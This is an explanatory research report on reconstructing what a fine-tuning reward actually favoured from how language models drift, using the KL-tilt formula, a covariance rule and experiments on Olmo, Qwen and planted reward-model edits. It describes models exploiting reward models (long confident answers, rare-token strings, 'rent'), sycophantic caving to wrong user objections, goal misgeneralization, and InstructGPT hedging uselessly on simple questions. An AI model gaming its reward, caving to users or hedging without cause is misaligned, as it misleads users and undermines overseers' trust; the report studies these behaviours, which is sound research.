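# Inferring what a reward really rewarded from what fine-tuning made language models forget

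## Preference training and the gap between the intended and the actual reward

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To build a chat assistant, developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data until it behaves like an assistant. Much of the fine-tuning uses a reward, a number assigned to each answer, and adjusts the model to produce answers with higher rewards. Developers choose the reward for a purpose, but it can also favour things they didn't intend, and the finished model may be overconfident, repetitive, or wrong about facts it used to get right. This report is about whether anyone can work backwards from those unwanted changes to what the reward favoured.

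### What each stage of training supplies

Pretraining, or training on raw text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may continue a question rather than answer it. When OpenAI researchers showed the base model GPT-3 a short program and asked what a list in it was for, it continued with four multiple-choice options. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. The model is trained to match the statistics of text, while the user has some other goal. For many goals, such as being funny, nobody can write down a formula to train on.

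Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids the need for a formula by training the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The GPT-3 example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT and set the pattern for most later work. The team hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage.

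The next stage is preference training, which uses comparisons that mark one answer as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well under it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Many current pipelines then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order for the next generation of the models. The Olmo models are unusually well suited to studying what a reward really rewarded because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes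 the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights.

### From pairwise judgments to a score

Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores they used what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the judge preferred, $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected, and $r$ for the score. The model assumes

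$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95% of the time. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities the same. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make people's judgments as probable as possible.

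A preference pair records which answer won but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer or more confidently worded, a reward model can fit the data by rewarding length or confident wording. The judgments are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training data with 69.6% accuracy.

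DPO has a reward too, although no separate network computes it. For a model $\pi_\theta$ trained from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the reference policy), the implicit reward of an answer $y$ is $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. This is the log of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability, times a constant $\beta$.

Reinforcement learning searches hard for text that a reward model scores highly, but the reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons. Its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike anything in those comparisons, and the search will find text whose scores are too high. *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, one of the Olmo researchers, gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that happen to score well. The model does get better at earning the score, even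 on new prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

The standard defence is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers the trained model itself gives, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference policy and a small one lets the reward move it a long way. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and gave overoptimization of the reward model as their reason for the penalty. The penalty has a useful by-product, a formula for the ideal trained policy, which the next section uses. It is no longer universal,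 though. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent models trained without it, along with many RLVR recipes.

### Intended reward, effective reward and acquired goal

Half of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model came from a shortcut called delta learning. For each prompt, a large model (Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba) wrote the answer labelled as chosen, and a tiny one from the same family (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the answer labelled as rejected. The developers assumed the large model's answer would be better, which is usually true, and nobody compared the two.

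The intended reward, what the developers wanted to encourage, was answer quality. The effective reward, what the training signal actually favoured, was fairly precisely anything that made a text more likely to come from the big model than from the tiny one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the reward that best explains such labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the text. Quality is surely a large part of that ratio, but the models differ in other ways too, including that the big model gives in to users far more readily.

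Blank and colleagues measured caving with 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then objected, in one of eleven phrasings such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RLVR. They also trained fifteen more models on answers from other pairs of teachers, and the log-ratio of the two teachers' caving rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

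Oddly, the preference data contain no caving. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user was typically asking for something the previous answer had missed. The preference for agreeable text was slight in any one pair but spread across many harmless-looking pairs. By this report's definition, the reward is misspecified because its effective preferences differ from the intended ones.

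Neither the intended reward nor the actual one settles what the trained model now tends to pursue, if it pursues anything. Olmo's switching could come from a general tendency to please, from treating any objection as evidence of a mistake, or from copying the big model's conversational manner with no aim behind it, and all of these would give similar results on the test. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that optimizing an objective does not guarantee a model that pursues it rather than some stand-in for it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that different motivations can all produce behaviour that training would reinforce. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected cases where the reward was correctly specified and the system still learned to pursue something else, which became visible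 only in new situations. A bad goal in a model therefore does not prove that the reward was bad, and anyone inferring the reward from behaviour has to account for the goal the model acquired.

### Drift, forgetting and suppression

Drift here means any change in a model's behaviour or ability from before a training stage to after it, including improvements, changes of style and losses. Forgetting is drift in which the model fails at something it did correctly before.

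Researchers measure forgetting in two ways that can disagree. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average score on a set of benchmarks after training from the average before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object that gains and losses cancel in an average, so a model that loses fifty facts and gains fifty others appears unchanged. They count the individual questions that went from right to wrong, then subtract the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, a model that guessed randomly on two-option questions both before and after training would appear to have forgotten 25% of them.

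Even a careful count of lost answers does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the ability may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the model and a different prompt can bring it out. Olmo's caving is an especially clear case of suppression, since the model had given the correct answer one turn earlier.

Laboratory work suggests that fine-tuning suppresses abilities quickly but erases them slowly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The networks' use of the dropped rules soon fell from about half of all cases to almost none, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that recall of one set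 of facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new facts and then came back, although the old facts never appeared in training again. Neither experiment used a preference reward, so suppression looks like a normal result of fine-tuning, and finding it after preference training does not by itself show that the reward caused it.

### Why a loss might be better evidence than a gain

The developer of a model knows the intended reward. An outsider often has only the models, and sometimes not all of them. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues compared 14 pairs of base and finished models from four families and noted that the training recipes are not fully public. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model to compare it with, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. But anyone who has the models from before and after training can measure the drift between them.

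Even with access to the preference data, a developer may not be able to tell what the effective reward was. All of Olmo's preference data is public, but the effective reward was evident from the model's caving, which reading the data would not have revealed. Blank and colleagues tried removing as many as 60,000 suspect examples, chosen by a method that works for other behaviours, and the rate of caving barely changed.

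The reason to look at losses in particular is that developers pick the gains in advance, measure them throughout, and use them to choose between candidate models. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the Olmo 3 team released the checkpoint with better maths, code and reasoning scores over others that did best on automated chat ratings. A higher maths score in the released model therefore reflects what the team was checking, and would probably appear under almost any workable reward. Developers don't aim for losses, and selection mostly works against the ones they watch for. Unwatched losses can be large. Oh and colleagues gave one Google model, Gemma 4 31B, 128 tries at each of a set of simulated shopping tasks. Post-training raised its single-try accuracy, the figure most people report, and raised the share of tasks it solved on every try from zero to 26%. But it also raised the share it never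 solved from 12.4% to 44%.

Researchers began inferring what a reward had favored from unrequested changes in a model's behavior almost as soon as RLHF was used for chat models. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

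A loss may have nothing to do with the reward, since training disturbs a network in many ways (a later section covers the rival causes). The early history of the "alignment tax" gives this objection some support. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and Ouyang and colleagues then found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported severe losses in small models but none on average in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, which improved when tested without worked examples.

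Ouyang and colleagues reversed InstructGPT's losses on the two reading-comprehension tests they used for tuning by mixing some ordinary pretraining text back into the RLHF stage, which lowered the reward very little. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores. If the reward had favoured bad reading comprehension, restoring the skill should have lowered the reward substantially. It fell only slightly, so the reward probably depended little on reading comprehension, and an observer who took those losses as a sign of what the reward favoured would have been wrong.

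A much stricter test links Olmo's caving to the reward. Blank and colleagues kept the delta-learning prompts and both sets of answers but swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as chosen. The trained model caved 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped labels. It is very hard to explain a change that follows the sign of the reward as general degradation from training. However, this test requires the preference data and the means to train again, and an outsider with two sets of weights has only the pattern of changes between them as evidence.

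## How a reward changes behaviour, including behaviour it never scored

Training on Olmo's preference data made the model cave to users more often, even though nobody had scored the data for caving. The standard theory of KL-penalised training explains such side effects. Its formula for the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly leads to a short approximation of how much any feature of the answers should change.

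### The policy that training aims for

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. A policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y)$, and the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, find the maximum without any calculus. Since $r(y)$ is the same as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

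$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$ itself. (Setting derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier gives the same result, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026).)

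The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, which is an exponential tilt of the old policy. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces its history through control theory and older reinforcement learning, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

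The smaller the penalty weight $\beta$, the more a difference in reward counts. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward were perfect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the similar point that under a weak penalty, the target policy itself tends to concentrate on few answers. Some loss of variety can therefore come from a small $\beta$ rather than a flaw in the reward, which matters for the later section on variety and typicality bias.

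The tilt only reweights answers that the old policy could already give. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds. An answer can lose probability despite a decent score, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and other answers may have scored higher.

### From answers to features

Drift is usually a change in some feature across many answers, such as their length or the number of hedging phrases. Write $f(y)$ for the amount of the feature in an answer, and $w(y) = \pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ for the factor by which training changed the answer's probability. The average of $w$ under the old policy is always 1, so

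$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(w, f)$$

A feature becomes more common if the answers that gained probability tended to have more of it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) recognised this as the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The equation is exact for any feature that can be determined from the prompt and the answer, and it holds for any training method that only shifts probability among answers the old policy could give.

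At the optimum $w = e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If the rewards for a prompt differ by much less than $\beta$, then $w$ is close to $1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The constants drop out of a covariance, which leaves the covariance rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(f, r)$$

The covariance is among answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own $Z$, and the overall change is the average over prompts. Suppose models hedge more on hard questions, and hard questions earn lower rewards. Under the rule, that correlation alone does not change how much the model hedges. The change depends on whether more hedged answers score worse than less hedged answers to the same question.

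Here is an example with four answers that start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Hedging phrases | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 53.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 19.7% |
| 0 | 2 | 25% | 7.2% |

The average reward and the average number of hedges both start at 1. The average of their product is 0.5, so the covariance is $0.5 - 1 \times 1 = -0.5$. The rule predicts that average hedging will fall from 1 to 0.5, and the exact tilt gives 0.54. With $\beta = 5$, both give about 0.90. The rule is an approximation for small changes, so it does worse when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.5$ it predicts zero hedges, while the exact value is 0.24, and for any smaller $\beta$ it predicts a negative number.

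Suppose these rewards came from a checker that counted correct points in each answer and ignored the wording. Hedging would still fall by almost half, because the better answers in this batch happened to hedge less. A different reward, which started at 2 and took off a point for every hedge, would give these four answers the same scores and produce the same trained model. A lost behaviour therefore suggests a correlation with the reward, which may or may not have penalised the behaviour itself. Deleting the hedges from an answer and scoring it again would distinguish the two rewards, because the checker's score would stay the same while the other score would go up.

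The same ambiguity applies to gains. InstructGPT's contractors may have rewarded hedging itself, as Ouyang and colleagues suspected, or they may have preferred answers that were more careful in substance and also contained more hedges. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that sycophancy which its reward models merely failed to detect persisted through training without growing, as one would expect under the same rule for a flaw with little covariance with the reward.

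### Sycophancy from a reward for correct arithmetic

Soubki and colleagues deliberately produced a side effect like this. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the chosen letter was correct. They varied how often the hint was right across training conditions, from 10% to 90%, and added a control with no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

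The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions with hints that were always wrong. It compared how often the model picked a given wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, the difference was near zero at the end of training. Each question had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

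The problem lay in the prompts, not the scoring. Presumably this very small model, which had to answer with a single letter, was right less often on its own than the better hints were, so answers that agreed with the hint tended to be correct. Someone who saw only the finished model might well wrongly conclude that its trainers had rewarded agreement with users.

Adding up the covariances over training reproduced the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033 in every condition. This is a weak test of the theory, because the calculation uses the probabilities from before and after each update, so the identity has to hold. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism rather than a way to forecast training.

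Their second experiment is a little closer to a forecast. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems and followed 15 features of its internal activity, chosen by how strongly they correlated with the reward before training. Positively correlated features generally rose and negatively correlated ones generally fell, with most of the movement in the first three to five of 20 steps. The initial correlation was therefore a rough guide to the direction in which each feature would move, but not to how far.

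### One early training step

A real training run starts at the reference policy, moves away in small steps, and may stop long before reaching $\pi^*$. A similar rule holds for a single step. In an idealised method called the natural policy gradient, a step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average for that prompt. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that this step is identical to the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses the same form.

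This is the same tilt, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. The same approximation gives a change of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$ after one step, and about $\eta t\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$ after $t$ early steps.

The penalty weight $\beta$ is missing from this version because the model starts out identical to the reference policy. The KL divergence is zero there, which is its minimum, so a small move in any direction costs almost nothing. The pull back towards the reference grows as the model moves away, until it balances the push from the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, join the two cases in one expression. If $\kappa$ is the number that multiplies the covariance, then after $t$ steps

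$$\kappa(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}$$

When $t$ is small, this is roughly $\eta t$, and when $t$ is large, it levels off at $1/\beta$. A higher learning rate gets the model to the same end point sooner. For recent models whose developers dropped the KL penalty, the only end point is total collapse onto the best-scoring answers, so only the small-$t$ approximation is useful.

Actual training differs from this picture. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that an ordinary gradient step changes an answer's logit (its log-probability, up to a constant) in proportion to the answer's advantage times its current probability. Rare answers therefore hardly move. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related covariance formula for the change in a model's entropy, a measure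 of how spread out its choices are, and found only weak correlations from step to step. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real runs use a different optimizer.

The theory also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some prompts can change its behaviour on others. Olmo learned to give in during a kind of conversation that its preference data hardly contained. The covariance rule has no term for this effect, so experiments are needed to show how well it works on a real language model.

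### Planted prices and forecasts fixed in advance

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether one can compute, before any training, how editing a reward model will change the policy. Under the covariance rule, compared with continued training on the old reward model, each feature should change by $\kappa$ times its average within-prompt covariance with $\Delta r$, where $\Delta r$ is an answer's new score minus its old score. Computing this takes only a sample of the current model's answers and their scores under both reward models.

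They compared this forecast with a more obvious one based on what they call prices. A feature's price is the average drop in score when a script deletes the feature from an answer and changes nothing else. In the hedging example, the price of a hedge under the checker was zero, but hedging still fell. The price forecast uses the change in each feature's price and the features' usual correlations with one another to predict how the features will change.

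The policies were six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each had already been through supervised fine-tuning and 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to 3,000 preference pairs. These six parent models had learned to format heavily. A typical answer was about 500 tokens long and contained roughly 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers.

To change how much reward particular features earn, the team retrained the reward model on its original pairs of answers plus 2,997 new ones. Most of the new pairs compared an answer with the same answer minus one feature. Each pair's label was the probability that the first answer beats the second. For a placebo reward model, the team used the old reward model's own probabilities, so retraining should leave its preferences unchanged. For the treated models, they shifted the probabilities on the pairs for chosen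 features to raise or lower the reward for those features. Only the labels differed between the retrained models, which shared the same base model, random seed, data and data order.

The reward scored four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. Each feature had a higher and a lower setting, which made sixteen possible combinations. Eight treated models covered half of them, a standard design for estimating several effects at once. On the parents' own answers, 15 of the 16 planted changes for headers and list markers went in the intended direction and were clearly larger than the noise.

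The team first trained each parent for 50 steps against the placebo. They then made nine copies of each parent and trained every copy for another 200 steps, one against the placebo and eight against the treated models, for a total of 54 runs. Before starting these runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every parent, scored them with all the reward models, computed both forecasts, and fixed the analysis plan.

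In two of the eight treated models, answer length grew out of control. By step 200, 48% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's had hit the 1,024-token limit, so the team excluded both models from the main analysis under a rule written in advance. That left six treated models and four features, or 24 changes. The team called 20 of these changes stable because the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six parents.

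By steps 160 to 200, all 20 stable changes had gone in the direction the covariance forecast predicted, and 18 of them already had by steps 20 to 30. The price forecast also got all 20 directions right at the end, so direction alone doesn't favour either method. The covariance forecast was better at predicting the size of the changes. Over headers, list markers and length, it explained 82% of the change and the price forecast explained 50%, where 0% means no better than predicting no change. These percentages are somewhat generous to both methods, because the team fitted one scaling coefficient per feature to the results and had fixed only the direction and relative size of each feature's changes in advance.

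Nearly all of the gap between the methods comes from length.

| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |

Length has no separately measured effect on the score, since nobody can delete length from an answer and keep the rest. A forecast based on the measured effects of individual features, such as headers, can therefore predict a change in length only from the changes in those features. But retraining a reward model to score headers higher can also raise its scores for the long answers in which headers usually appear, by more than the headers themselves account for. The full difference in scores, $\Delta r$, includes this extra increase, which the individual feature effects leave out.

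One treated reward model lowered the reward for headers, list markers and summaries. Longer answers contain more of these, so the forecast based on these rewards was that answers would get shorter by about half a standard deviation. Instead, they got longer by 1.28 standard deviations. The covariance forecast was a rise of 0.62, which was too small but in the right direction. An outsider who saw the longer answers and concluded that the new reward model favoured length would have been right about its scores, even though its builders had not planted that preference.

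The effects of individual features on reward also aren't additive. Deleting headers and bold text lowered an answer's reward by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. When reward depends on combinations of features, one number per feature can't describe the reward model.

The result carried over to other settings. The team repeated the design on three parents with GRPO, a widely used method that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. With the forecast adjusted for that division, all 22 stable changes were in the forecast direction, and covariance explained 75% against 55% for prices. The team then replaced the reward model with three better ones trained on more data, which is closer to what a developer would do. They kept the scaling coefficients from the planted-price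 runs, so this tested the forecast's sizes out of sample. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of all seven stable changes and explained 66% of the change, though with one of the three upgrades the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as forecast.

These figures may not apply to every kind of drift, because all the features were formatting or length, which vary a great deal between answers to the same prompt and are easy to count. The experiment did not measure calibration or factual recall, and it used a single small policy model.

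### Where the forecast failed

In the covariance rule, $f$ can be any number attached to an answer, including how much the reward model overrates it. Wang and colleagues also scored every answer with two stronger reward models. They called the gap between the ordinary score (the proxy) and the stronger models' score *rent*, a term from their group's earlier *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. A developer who could forecast rent would be able to tell which edits to a reward model make it harder to exploit.

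Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six planted edits almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. One edit, which lowered the price of headers and raised the price of list markers, was forecast to reduce rent the most and did so in the early window, but by the end it had increased rent more than any of the others. The reversal also occurred when the team equalised the spread of the reward models' scores (−0.60) and under GRPO (−0.83).

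The rule's early success was in ranking very small differences. All six edits were then within about 0.03 standard deviations of the placebo, and by the end their differences from it ranged from almost nothing to 0.23. The three upgrades to better reward models had larger forecast effects and kept their order through step 200. So the rule may be good enough to compare edits that differ a lot, but unreliable for edits whose first effects nearly cancel.

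The reason the order reversed is less certain, because the team did this part of the analysis after seeing the results. The edits that raised rent most were generally those that moved the policy furthest from its starting point, and it moved furthest when the price of headers fell. The team had computed the covariances from the answers the model gave at the start, and a model that has moved a long way gives different answers. In a follow-up experiment, they recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward after 400 steps under a price cut. It had doubled with $\beta = 0.02$ and changed sign with $\beta = 0.005$, so in the second case the edit meant to discourage formatting was now encouraging it. The team doesn't know why the sign changed.

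At step 200, the forecasts for formatting and length still held, but the forecast for rent had already failed. Most of the late increase in rent came from something that none of the five measured features captured. If those features had contributed to rent as they usually do, their observed changes would have lowered it by 0.01, but it rose by 0.12 on average. A reward can evidently change a model in ways that a sensible list of features misses.

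### Training stops short of the optimum

The runs used $\beta = 0.005$, so the multiplier $\kappa$ would have been $1/\beta = 200$ if they had reached the optimum. After 200 steps, the fitted values of $\kappa$ were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length.

To check whether the gap was due to unfinished training, Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headers and list markers and ran 400 steps at three values of $\beta$, from three parent models, with a placebo run for each. The initial response was about the same at every $\beta$, at 0.12 to 0.15 extra formatting elements per step, as the single-step rule predicts. The response then levelled off, so more training would not have closed the gap. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the final response, but it only rose from 3.9 to 7.4 extra elements per answer.

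The team conjectures that something in the optimization, perhaps the finite size of the steps or the clipping of large updates, acts as a second, hidden penalty on moving away from the reference. A hidden penalty of about 0.0065 on top of the official $\beta$ fits all three curves well. If that is right, someone who inferred the reward differences from the change in the model using only the official 0.005 would estimate them at about 43% of their true size. But the correction isn't constant. In a later experiment, the estimated hidden penalty was 0.0029 after $\beta$ was raised, and there was no sign of one after $\beta$ was lowered.

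## Reconstructing a reward by comparing the model before and after

The tilt formula turns a reward into a trained policy. Someone who has the model from before training and the model from after can try to run the formula backwards. Putting the prompt $x$ back into the notation, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

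An answer's reward is $\beta$ times its log ratio (the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this rearrangement. In the hedging example from the previous section, $\beta$ was 1. The answer with no hedges went from 25% to 53.4%, a log ratio of 0.76, and the answer with two hedges went from 25% to 7.2%, a log ratio of −1.24. The log ratios differ by 2, which matches the true difference in reward.

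With this method, researchers don't have to guess beforehand which features the reward favoured. But the formula holds exactly only at the optimum, and even there many different rewards fit the same two models.

### What the two models cannot settle

The two models are not enough to compute $\beta \ln Z(x)$, because $Z$ depends on the unknown reward. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes $Z$ but not the ideal policy. A log ratio therefore measures an answer's reward only relative to other answers to the same prompt. If a reward penalized every answer about medicine by the same amount, the penalty would not change the ideal trained model.

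The comparison also can't recover the reward's scale, because only $r/\beta$ affects the policy. Doubling the rewards and $\beta$ together leaves the policy unchanged. Knowing the official $\beta$ does not always fix this. Wang and colleagues' runs stopped short of the optimum, so inverting the formula there would have made the rewards look too small. Models trained without a KL penalty have no $\beta$, and their log ratios depend on how long training lasted as well as on the reward.

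The reconstruction is also limited by what the model writes, because reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model produces during training. Any other text still has a log ratio, since a language model gives nearly every string some probability, but no reward acted on that text directly. If two features always occur together in the answers, the log ratios can't show which one was rewarded.

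Suppose a model can answer a question in one of two ways, short and hedged or long and confident. Reward A gives one point for confident wording, with $\beta = 0.5$. Reward B gives every answer five points and a long answer two more, with $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Before | Reward A | Reward B | After, under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged | 60% | 0 | 5 | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 40% | 1 | 7 | 83.1% |
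| Short, confident | 0% | 1 | 5 | 0% |

Under both rewards, $r/\beta$ is 2 points higher for the long, confident answer, so the trained policies are identical, and sampling from them can't reveal whether the reward favoured confidence or length. The difference would matter if a later model wrote short, confident answers, which only reward A would encourage.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has dealt with this problem since the late 1990s. The most complete treatment is *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which groups together all the rewards that would produce the same observations. Even with unlimited data, an observer can at best identify the right group, and if the group has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable. The ambiguity is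 harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same answer to the observer's question.

One of their theorems covers policies very similar to $\pi^*$. It assumes a bonus for randomness rather than a penalty for leaving a reference policy, but the two are equivalent if $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is treated as a known part of the reward. Such a policy and $\beta$ together determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One of them shifts reward between different possible results of the same action, which hardly matters for text because adding a token has only one result.

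The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number to every partial text and adds to each token's reward the number after it minus the number before it. Over a whole answer, these additions cancel except for the number attached to the prompt, which is the per-prompt constant again. This holds at least when later rewards aren't discounted, as they commonly are elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore can't show where in an answer the reward fell. The policy is the same whether a flattering first sentence is rewarded immediately or by the same amount at the last token.

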